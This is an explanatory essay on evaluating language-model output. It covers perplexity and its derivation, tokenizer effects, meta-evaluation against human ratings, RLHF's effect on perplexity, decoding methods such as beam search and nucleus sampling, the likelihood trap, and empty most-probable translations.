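# Evaluating generated stories and translations with perplexity, human judgement and model judges

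## Perplexity, quality and how the two are compared

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. It can write by choosing one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the process. People use language models to write stories and to translate, and researchers evaluate the results in three main ways. They can compute perplexity, a number based directly on a model's probabilities. They can also ask people to rate the text, or prompt a second language model, called a model judge, to rate it instead.

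Perplexity takes the least work of the three methods because it needs no readers or rating scale, but it is also the least directly connected with quality. Researchers test how closely any such score tracks quality by comparing it with human ratings of the same texts, which they call meta-evaluation.

### Tokens, prediction and decoding

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

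At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models*, the vocabulary has four words, and after "So long and thanks for" the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training adjusts the model, token by token over a huge amount of text, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

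Decoding is the step that picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would come up about one time in twelve. Temperature sampling first divides the scores by a chosen number, the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. It works well for translation, where the source text limits what the output can say, but for most other tasks people prefer the more varied text that sampling gives. The same model can therefore produce very different texts depending on the decoding method.

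### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an event with probability 1/2 carries one bit, 1/4 carries two and 1/8 carries three. In practice, bits measure the length of a message. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, borrow a textbook example in which a gambler sends a bookmaker the name of one of eight horses. If all eight are equally likely, each message takes three bits. If the gambler backs one horse half the time, another a quarter of the time and the rest less often, using shorter codes for the favourites reduces the average to two bits. This average is the entropy of the choice, which is the lowest average any code can achieve.

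A code built on the wrong probabilities does worse. Cross-entropy is the average cost when the events follow one distribution and the code follows another. For language, the events are the tokens that people really wrote and the code is the model. For a text $W$ of $N$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_N$, the estimate is

$$H(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})$$

and perplexity turns it back from bits into a number of choices:

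$$\mathrm{PPL}(W) = 2^{H(W)} = P(W)^{-1/N}$$

where $P(W)$ is the probability of the whole text, the product of the token probabilities.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The total is 8 bits, or 2 bits per token, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. The other formula also gives 4, because the product of the four probabilities is 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as for a choice among four equally likely options. Most software uses natural logarithms and raises $e$, rather than 2, to the average, which leaves the perplexity unchanged.

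A model with a perplexity of 4 does not necessarily guess one token in four correctly. For example, a choice between two outcomes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a perplexity of about 1.38. The reciprocal of that is about 0.72, but always guessing the likelier outcome is right 90% of the time.

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. No model can reach that on human writing, which is not fully predictable even to a reader who knows the language perfectly. In the long run, cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the text source, and the gap between the two measures the model's error. Nobody knows the exact entropy of English, so a perplexity of 12 means little on its own. It becomes useful when compared with another model's perplexity on the same text.

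### Where perplexity came from and what it is good for

Fred Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity in 1977, in work on speech recognition. They wanted to measure how hard a recognition task was. Vocabulary size was a poor guide because a system with a thousand-word vocabulary may have only a handful of plausible words to choose from at any given point. Perplexity counts the plausible words, weighted by their probabilities.

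Perplexity suits speech recognition well because the recognizer has to pick out what the speaker said from phrases that sound alike, such as Jurafsky and Martin's "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish". A model that better predicts what people say is therefore directly useful. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes results in which the recognizer's error rate, on a log-odds scale, rose almost linearly with the language model's entropy. But by the end of the 1990s, speech researchers had collected many cases in which a model with much lower perplexity brought no matching drop in errors. Jurafsky and Martin still advise confirming any improvement in perplexity by testing the model on a real task.

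Perplexity remains a good way to compare models as predictors. The same chapter compares three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The first model ignored context and had a perplexity of 962. The second used the previous word and had a perplexity of 170, and the third used the previous two words and had a perplexity of 109. These perplexities equal about 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word, so most of the improvement came from the first word of context.

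Such a comparison is fair only if the test text is new to the models and the models use the same tokens. A model that has already seen the text will look better than it is. To see why the tokens matter, suppose a second tokenizer splits the four-token text above into two longer tokens, and its model gives the whole text the same probability as before, 1/256. The total is still 8 bits, but that is now 4 bits per token, so the perplexity rises from 4 to 16 even though the text is exactly as predictable as it was.

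The usual remedy is to divide the text's total negative log-likelihood by a property of the text itself, such as its length in bytes. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte, or perplexity per word or per byte, for this reason. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models by bits per byte on 18,523 held-out documents, including books, web pages, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles.

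Bits per byte fixes the example above by giving both models the same score, but it still depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For such a model, a larger vocabulary lowers the probability of each token, which worsens the score, but it also cuts the text into fewer tokens, which improves it. These effects do not cancel. The score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. Some pairs of tokenizer and model therefore have an advantage before any training. The safest comparison is still between models that share a tokenizer and are scored on the same text.

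### Predicting text, being probable and being good

People use perplexity to answer different questions that are easy to confuse. One is how well a model predicts human text, which held-out perplexity measures. The researcher runs the model over human writing that was not in its training data and computes perplexity from the average negative log-probability per token. At each position, the model receives the human author's preceding words, even where it would have generated different ones. The model generates no text during this test, so decoding settings don't affect the result. A model has the same held-out perplexity whether its stories are generated at a temperature of 0.1 or 1, even if they are repetitive at one temperature and lively at the other.

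The probability a model assigns to a particular output is a separate matter, and it depends heavily on length. At 2 bits per token, a sentence of ten tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and a story of a thousand tokens has a probability of $2^{-2000}$. All good stories and almost all bad ones are extremely improbable. Dividing by length makes texts easier to compare. Researchers also compute the perplexity of machine-written text under a second model, which they call generative perplexity, but this still measures how predictable the text is.

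The quality of the output depends on what readers want from it, such as a plot that holds together or a translation they can rely on. The formula for perplexity contains no term for either. Whether probability tracks these qualities is therefore an empirical question, and the relationship may hold for one kind of text or one range of probabilities but not for others.

Translation makes the gap between perplexity and quality easy to see. *Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2024) lists ten human translations of a single Chinese sentence, including "Israeli officials are responsible for airport security" and "Israel is in charge of the security at this airport". If a model gave each of the ten a probability of 0.1 and everything else zero, its loss on any one of them would be 3.3 bits. That loss reflects the freedom of the task, but a test that scores the model on one reference translation (a human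 version used for comparison) still counts it against the model.

A translation must also be faithful to its source. The chapter *Machine Translation* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook distinguishes adequacy (how well the translation captures the exact meaning of the source) from fluency (how natural and grammatical it is in the target language). "Egypt is responsible for the airport's security" is as fluent as Koehn's examples but names the wrong country. A model given only the English cannot detect the error. A translation model is also given the Chinese and should assign the wrong country a lower probability. But it also assigns lower probabilities to unusual word order and rare synonyms, so a clumsy but accurate translation can get the same score as a fluent but false one.

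Unlike translations, stories have no source to be faithful to, and the range of acceptable outputs is far wider. An old woman who opens her door at night may find a soldier, a goose or her dead husband, and a good writer could continue from any of them. A model must divide its probability among all of these, and the split depends on how often similar things happen in its training text rather than on which continuation would make the best story.

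### Measuring agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually compare a measure with human ratings by computing a correlation coefficient. The common coefficients range from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no association.

- Pearson's $r$ measures how close the paired scores lie to a straight line.
- Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ computed on ranks instead of scores, so only the order matters.
- Kendall's $\tau$ takes every pair of texts and subtracts the share that the two measures order differently from the share that they order alike.

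If people rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a measure gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1 because the order is the same, while Pearson is only about 0.89. Lower perplexity is better, so if perplexity tracked quality, the two would be negatively correlated. The square of Pearson's $r$ is the share of the variation in one score that a linear fit on the other accounts for. When Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers, bits per byte correlated at −0.30 with scores on a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation has the expected sign, but bits per byte accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

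A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics, cites one study in which the metrics assessed adequacy better than fluency and another in which most metrics tracked fluency better than accuracy.

The unit of comparison matters at least as much. At system level, researchers average each system's scores over all its texts and correlate the averages. At item level (called segment level in translation research), they correlate the scores text by text. *MetaMetrics* (2024) does this by pooling the texts from all systems into one list. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) instead compares the systems' translations of each source sentence. This is a stricter test because differences in difficulty between source sentences can't inflate the result.

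A measure can do well at system level and badly at item level. Suppose every story by system A deserves 70 points out of 100 and every story by system B deserves 65, and a measure adds to each score an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. If we compare one story from each system, the measured difference averages 5 points with a standard deviation of about 28, so A's story scores higher only about 57 per cent of the time. If we instead compare averages over 400 stories per system, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks by a factor of 20, to about 1.4 points, and A scores higher in more than 999 tests out of 1,000.

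Real measures behave much like this. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results for BLEU, an older score that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. For translation into English, BLEU correlated above 0.9 with human scores at system level and below 0.5 at segment level. *Experts, Errors, and Context* also found much lower correlations for segments than for systems across the measures it tested. A researcher could use such a score to choose between two translation systems, but would often pick wrongly when using it to find the best of five translations of one sentence.

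Some of the noise in item-level comparisons comes from the human raters. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) predicted each rater's average score from those of two others who had rated the same segments. The prediction error was more than three times as large for the least predictable rater as for the most predictable. Unreliable human scores lower item-level correlations even for an excellent measure, which is one reason researchers also report how much raters agree.

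Averaging helps only with errors that make some scores too high and others too low. If the measure in the example also gave every story by system B an extra 10 points, B would come out 5 points ahead, and adding more stories would only make this wrong result look more certain.

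## Why a good fit to human text does not guarantee good output

Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and in some experiments the models that predicted it better also generated better text. Shen and colleagues reported in 2017 that human ratings of generated sentences correlated closely with perplexity. In 2020, a team at Google found the same correlation across versions of the chatbot Meena.

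### The Meena experiment

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained versions of a chatbot on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, varying the number of layers, the length of training and a few other design choices. They then computed each version's perplexity on held-out conversations and asked crowd workers to label its replies.

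A worker first decided whether a reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Workers were asked about specificity because a vague reply can make sense in many conversations. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" got 70% for sensibleness, but none of its replies were specific, so its final score was 35%.

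The team collected labels in two tests. In the first, every version replied to the same 1,477 short conversations, and five workers labelled each reply. In the second, workers chatted with each version about anything they liked, for 100 conversations of at least 14 turns. Perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in scores in the first test and 93% in the second (correlations of about −0.97 and −0.96). The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72% in the second test, compared with 86% for people.

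These are system-level correlations, so they don't show whether perplexity could be used to pick the better of two replies. The versions also shared the same training data, the same vocabulary of about 8,000 word pieces and the same decoding method, which drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable. They differed mostly in how well each network had learned to predict conversation.

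Changing only the decoding method raised the scores substantially. Drawing 20 candidate replies instead of one raised the score by about 10 points. Restricting each draw to the 40 most probable tokens, at a temperature of 1, raised the best version's score from 72% to 74%, and a rule that removed replies repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%. Perplexity stayed at 10.2 throughout because the network had not changed. Decoding also affects how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) reports that nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, matched human text more closely on this measure than plain sampling did.

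Meena's perplexity of 10.2 is per token (a word piece), so we can't compare it directly with the perplexity of a chatbot that uses a different tokenizer. Meena's training data contained 61 billion tokens for 40 billion words, or about 1.5 tokens per word. If the test conversations split the same way, its perplexity per word is about 35. The training text took up 341 gigabytes, or about 5.6 bytes per token, so Meena's 3.35 bits per token come to about 0.6 bits per byte.

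### A model that predicts well and writes noise

Low perplexity does not guarantee good output, even when the tokens and decoding method are fixed. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives a short proof for images that also applies to text.

Take a good language model $p$ and a source of random tokens $r$. Build a new model that makes one choice at the start of each document, using $p$ with probability 0.01 and $r$ with probability 0.99. The probability it gives to a document $W$ is

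$$q(W) = 0.01\,p(W) + 0.99\,r(W) \;\ge\; 0.01\,p(W)$$

and taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln q(W) \;\le\; -\ln p(W) + \ln 100$$

The new model therefore loses at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, on any document. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit.) For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is at most about 0.0046 nats per token. If $p$ has a perplexity of 20, the new model's perplexity is at most about 20.1, even though 99 of every 100 documents it generates are gibberish.

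The loss is so small because a held-out test gives the model the human author's preceding words at every step. Suppose that $r$ draws uniformly from 50,000 tokens and that $p$ gives each human token a probability of 1/20. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of noise. The first human token is 2,500 times as probable under $p$ as under $r$, so the odds become about 25 to 1 in favour of $p$. After the second token they are over 60,000 to 1, and the mixture then predicts almost exactly as $p$ does. When the model writes from scratch, it has no human words to shift the odds towards $p$.

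The same bound holds when people give the model a human-written prompt, as long as the model makes its random choice after the prompt. The prompt then can't steer the mixture towards $p$. The argument is weaker for short outputs. Spread over a translation of 25 tokens, 4.6 nats would raise a perplexity of 5 to about 6, which a researcher would notice. Over a long story, the increase would almost disappear.

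It is just as easy to construct a model with good output and poor perplexity. If a model reproduces its training texts at random, its output is as good as the human writing it copies, but its held-out perplexity is infinite because it gives any new text a probability of zero. Replacing 1% of its output with uniformly random tokens only lowers the perplexity to about 50,000, the size of the vocabulary. If we instead mix 99% recitation with 1% of the good model $p$, perplexity falls to about 20.1, the same as for the mixture that produced gibberish, even though nearly all of this mixture's output is human prose.

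Nobody would build these models on purpose, and we can't infer from the argument how often prediction and output quality diverge in models that people do build. Theis and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which image models with higher likelihood produced samples that fooled more human observers. They point out that the image patches were small and that all the models had been optimized for likelihood, and they suggest that the correlation might vanish among models with other training objectives. The Meena versions had also all been optimized for likelihood.

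### Preference training

Most chatbots now go through a stage of training with an objective other than simply predicting what a human author wrote next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and further training makes the kind of output they prefer more probable.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared the perplexity of two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with that of versions that had gone through RLHF. They used text from nine collections, including Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, recent BBC news and chat data. The RLHF versions had higher perplexity on all of them, even on the chat data, which resembles what RLHF trains a model to produce. They still had higher perplexity after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection.

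Part of the rise in perplexity could come from overconfidence, since perplexity heavily penalizes a model that gives the right token a tiny probability. To check this, Li and colleagues ignored the probabilities and looked only at how each model ranked possible next words. The RLHF models were also worse at this ranking. On story passages with the last word missing, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 made 7.6 wrong guesses on average before reaching the right word, and its RLHF version made 10.0. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6.

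The RLHF models had become much better at predicting their own text. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. In a sample of 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrase for a typical prompt appeared in about 60% of the RLHF model's answers. A model whose output is this repetitive will predict human text poorly, whether or not readers like what it writes.

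The perplexity study did not collect ratings, so evidence of whether readers like the result has to come from elsewhere. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) compares an RLHF model with the version it started from, which had already been fine-tuned on example answers. On English prompts, annotators preferred the RLHF model 62% of the time and the earlier version 5% when testing harmlessness, and 44% and 30% when testing helpfulness. Together, the two studies make it likely that raters often prefer a model with worse perplexity, but they tested different models, and neither measured both perplexity and preference on the same one. The preference study also compared the RLHF model with a fine-tuned model rather than a base model, and harmlessness is very different from story quality.

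Switching the test text to answers that people prefer doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Neither raising the probability of the better answers nor widening the gap in probability between better and worse answers consistently improved the model's chance of beating GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

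### What the average hides in a long text

Perplexity gives every token the same weight, even though some matter much more to readers than others. In a detective story of 5,000 tokens, ten tokens, such as the murderer's name, might depend on clues from much earlier. Suppose one model uses the clues and gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.5, while another fails to use them and gives each 0.01. If the models predict all the other tokens equally well, the second model's total loss is higher by 39 nats, which raises a perplexity of 20 to only about 20.2. A 1% advantage in perplexity on the other 4,990 tokens, perhaps from better predictions of commas and common phrases, would be enough to give the second model the lower overall perplexity.

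Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, tested whether this happens with real models. To find the tokens that depend on distant text, they had a strong model compute each token's log-probability twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. They kept a token if the full text raised its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes it over seven times as probable. Its probability with the full text also had to be above about 14%, to exclude tokens that are hard to predict in any case. They then computed each model's perplexity on only these key tokens in 50 government reports.

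The researchers correlated both versions of perplexity with scores on three sets of tasks. LongBench mainly contains realistic tasks, such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them. LongEval and RULER use artificial tasks, such as finding one line among more than a thousand. A useful measure should have a correlation near −1 with these scores.

| Task set | Perplexity on all tokens | Perplexity on key tokens |
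|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.97 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.85 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.83 |

On two of the three sets, ordinary perplexity even pointed slightly the wrong way. The average can miss key tokens because they are rare. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the same thresholds to 10,000 government reports and found that 1.42% of tokens qualified, or about 466 in a typical report of nearly 33,000 tokens.

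The rest of the text is mostly predictable from nearby words. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, had about the same perplexity as models built for far longer texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a strong correlation between perplexity and performance on practical tasks for short texts, but a much weaker one for long texts.

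These benchmarks test reading rather than writing. A model probably needs to be able to find a fact 20,000 tokens back to keep a long plot consistent, but it may still write a dull story. So low perplexity on key tokens would at best show that a model has one of the abilities a novelist needs.

Fang and colleagues blame the averaging and think perplexity works well when it is computed over the right tokens. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) agree that averaging causes trouble but argue that the formula has another flaw. To show the problem with averaging, they use a task in which a model must copy a string of 0s and 1s. They prove that if a common type of language model copies some string confidently at every length, then for long enough strings there is a nearly identical string that it copies wrongly, with almost no effect on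 perplexity. They tested this with a string of 0s that ends in a single 1. As the string gets longer, the model becomes more likely to end its copy with a 0, but the loss on that token, divided by the length, shrinks towards zero. A small model trained for the task behaved this way, and Google's Gemma 3 4B did too, with more noise.

Their other objection applies even to a single token. Perplexity rewards a model for being right and also for having a suitable level of confidence, and one can make up for the other. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, is right with frequency $a$ and always gives its choice a probability of $c$. Its average loss is

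$$-a\ln c-(1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident has a loss of 0.47 nats, or a perplexity of 1.60. A model that is right 85% of the time and 85% confident has a loss of 0.42 nats, or a perplexity of 1.53. The second model has the lower perplexity, but the first is right more often, so someone who sees only a model's top choice would prefer the first. Veličković and colleagues followed a model through training and found that choosing by perplexity led to this kind of wrong selection mainly on test data that differed from the training data.

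### When lower loss stops improving translations

Perplexity is more likely to track output quality in translation than in stories, because translation has a narrower range of good outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) tested how far a falling cross-entropy loss, and therefore a falling perplexity, leads to better translations. They trained 95 models of different sizes to translate between English and German, using 2.2 billion sentence pairs, and later added some larger models. For each model, they compared the loss on human reference translations with the BLEU score of the model's own output.

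The answer depended on how the test set was made. Suppose the task is to translate English into German. A source-original test set contains text that was written in English and professionally translated into German. A target-original set contains text that was written in German and professionally translated into English, so the model has to predict natural German.

On target-original sets, loss and BLEU improved together as the models grew. For the better models, the relationship closely followed a power law, $\mathrm{BLEU} = c\,L^{-k}$, where $L$ is the loss and $c$ and $k$ are fitted constants. On source-original sets, loss also kept improving as the models grew, but BLEU got worse beyond a certain size. The larger models had lower BLEU scores throughout training, so training for too long was not the cause. BLEURT, a learned metric, showed the same pattern, so the result is less likely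 to be a quirk of BLEU.

Part of the explanation may be that translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than text written directly in a language. The models soon learned most of what they could about it. Ghorbani and colleagues estimated how far each model's loss was above the lowest loss a model of any size could reach. Making their baseline model 2.5 times larger brought this gap below 0.05 on every source-original set, while the target-original sets required a model about 11 times larger. Once the gap is that small, further reductions in loss are tiny and may reflect the habits of professional translators more than accuracy.

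This is a problem because source-original sets are closer to how people use translation, as when someone has written an English text and wants it in German. The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers used beam search settings tuned for the baseline model for every model, so poorly suited decoding could explain some of the larger models' decline. They also relied on automatic metrics, and human raters might have placed the turning point elsewhere or seen none.

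Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, found a similar split between loss and output quality, but with a different cause. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on general web text. At intervals during this training, they took a copy, trained it further on translation examples, and measured its loss on translations and the quality of its output.

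When the web text was half English and half French, adding more of it improved both the loss and the quality of English-to-French translation. When the web text was all English, adding more still lowered the loss steadily, but BLEU and the learned metric COMET fluctuated and sometimes got worse. This happened when the set of translation examples was fairly small. With a large enough set, training on web text first made little difference to translation quality either way.

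A developer who looked only at the loss would have concluded that more English web text was worth adding. Isik and colleagues recommend scoring translations from several points in training instead. If the scores rise smoothly, a curve fitted to them can predict how much more data would help. If they fluctuate, the web text is probably a poor match for the task, and more of it may make the translations worse.

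## Why the most probable text is not the best text

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its perplexity is 1/0.6, or 1.67, the lowest of any sequence. A typical sequence, though, has about 60 heads and 40 tails, and a perplexity of 1.96.

The sequence of 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ different sequences with 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 8%. All the sequences with 50 to 70 heads together have a probability of about 97%, while the chance of tossing 100 heads is about $7 \times 10^{-23}$.

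Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, use this coin to explain two terms. The mode is the most probable outcome, here 100 heads. The typical set contains the outcomes that carry close to the average amount of information. If the entropy is $H$ bits per toss and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, a sequence $x$ of $N$ tosses belongs to the typical set when

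$$2^{-N(H+\varepsilon)} \le p(x) \le 2^{-N(H-\varepsilon)}$$

The coin's entropy is 0.97 bits, so a typical sequence of 100 tosses carries about 97 bits, while the mode carries only 74. With enough tosses, we will almost certainly get a sequence in the typical set, even if the tolerance is very small.

A language model's mode is its most probable complete text, and it can be just as unusual as getting 100 heads in 100 flips of a coin biased towards heads. Greedy decoding and beam search look for the mode or a text close to it, while plain sampling mostly produces typical texts. The typical set is only an analogy for text, because the theorem behind it assumes a kind of random process that language models don't follow. We can't infer from this which texts people prefer, so researchers had to test it.

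### Repetition and nucleus sampling

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested several decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters. They gave it the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They then computed the perplexity of the passages under GPT-2 itself and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

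| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search found text that GPT-2 could predict almost perfectly, but much of it was unreadable. When GPT-2 continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns this way, it got stuck on the name of a Mexican university and repeated it until the passage ended. GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, which makes further repetition more likely. Human writing regularly includes less predictable words. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, a better model would still not make human text the most probable.

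Plain sampling had the opposite problem, and turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". At each step, GPT-2 gives a tiny probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and these probabilities add up. If unsuitable tokens had a combined probability of 1% at each step, a passage of 200 tokens would have an 87% chance of including at least one. Once the model picks one, it continues from that mistake, which makes further odd choices more likely.

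Nucleus sampling removes this tail. It keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a chosen share of the total probability, then rescales their probabilities to add up to one. In the earlier example with "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08, a share of 0.9 keeps the first three, which add up to 0.92. Dividing by 0.92 raises them to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and "that" can no longer be picked.

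The number of kept tokens changes at every step, whereas top-k sampling always keeps the same number. Forty tokens may be far too many where only one word fits, and too few where hundreds of nouns would do.

The researchers also asked 20 people to rate how typical 200 passages from each method were. They combined these ratings with the model's probabilities into a score for how hard it is to tell the machine text from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, top-k sampling with 640 tokens scored 0.94, and plain sampling scored 0.67. Choosing a good cut-off therefore seems to matter more than choosing between nucleus and top-k sampling.

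### The likelihood trap

Beam search and plain sampling are two extremes. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) studied the range between them. For a given context, they generated 100 sentences of equal length, from very improbable to very probable under a version of GPT-2. Crowd workers rated each sentence on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

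Average ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. The researchers call this the likelihood trap. The sentences were equally long, so length can't explain the pattern.

Their examples include three continuations of a news item about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. The first, with a log-probability of −177, is nonsense. The second, at −74, is a sensible remark about the team's players, and the third, at −14, mostly repeats the opening of the article. If each is 30 tokens long, as in the paper's main experiment, their perplexities are about 365, 12 and 1.6. The sensible continuation's perplexity is close to the 12.38 that Holtzman and colleagues found for human text, and the repetitive one's is close to their figure for beam search.

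A single correlation coefficient would be a poor description of the relationship between probability and quality, because the correlation would be positive over the whole range of probabilities but negative among the most probable sentences. A researcher could therefore use probability to throw out gibberish, but not to choose the best of several fluent sentences.

Zhang and colleagues think the cause is how models are trained. The loss is large when a model gives human text a low probability, but much smaller when it gives bad text a fairly high probability. This is also why the mixture model in the previous section could predict well but generate gibberish.

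The team also compared decoding methods, using nearly 10,000 continuations. Plain sampling got the lowest ratings. When temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were set to produce equally varied text, they got similar ratings across a wide range of variety, and nucleus sampling was rated higher only when variety was low. Raters often disagreed, with a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.20, so these results apply to averages over many sentences.

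If both very low and very high perplexity are bad, a decoder could aim for a level in between. *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that does this by adjusting the number of candidate tokens during generation. Without this adjustment, text from top-k and nucleus sampling grew more predictable as it went on and ended in repetition when the cut-offs were strict, and grew less predictable and lost coherence when they were loose.

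### The right amount of information

More probable text is often better, but the most probable text is often terrible. Meister and colleagues call this the probability–quality paradox and explain it with information theory. A text's information content is its negative log-probability, so very probable text carries little information and can be dull, while very improbable text carries a lot and can be hard to follow. They hypothesize that text seems human when its information content is close to the average for human language, which they estimate with the entropy of a well-trained model.

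They tested the idea on news summaries and stories. For the stories, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of writing prompts and generated text with several decoding methods, including beam search and nucleus sampling. Five people rated the fluency and naturalness of each text from 0 to 7. For each prompt, the researchers also drew 100 plain samples to estimate the model's entropy.

People gave significantly higher ratings to texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy. Most of the worst-rated texts fell below this range. Fewer than 5% of all the texts were above it, so the experiment mainly shows that people dislike text that is too predictable.

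The right amount of information also isn't enough to make a text good. If the information content of plain samples is roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the mean, which is the entropy, yet Zhang's raters liked plain samples least. A story can also be fluent and natural but have no plot.

The hypothesis also depends on how well the model fits human text. A perfect model's samples would have the same average perplexity as human writing. In Holtzman's experiment, the model's samples had a perplexity of 22.73 and human text had 12.38, so text near that model's entropy would have been too surprising. The perplexity of real human text is a safer target than the model's own entropy.

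### When the most probable translation is empty

Beam search works better for translations than for stories, but the translations still contain mistakes. Researchers long assumed that these occurred because the search failed to find the most probable translation. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) tested this with a search that always finds it. Because adding a token can only lower a text's probability, the search can abandon any partial translation that is less probable than a complete one it has already found.

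Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search to find a model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences from an English–German news test. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty. Exact search had a BLEU score of 2.1, compared with 30.3 for a beam search that kept ten partial translations. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its translations were much better as a result.

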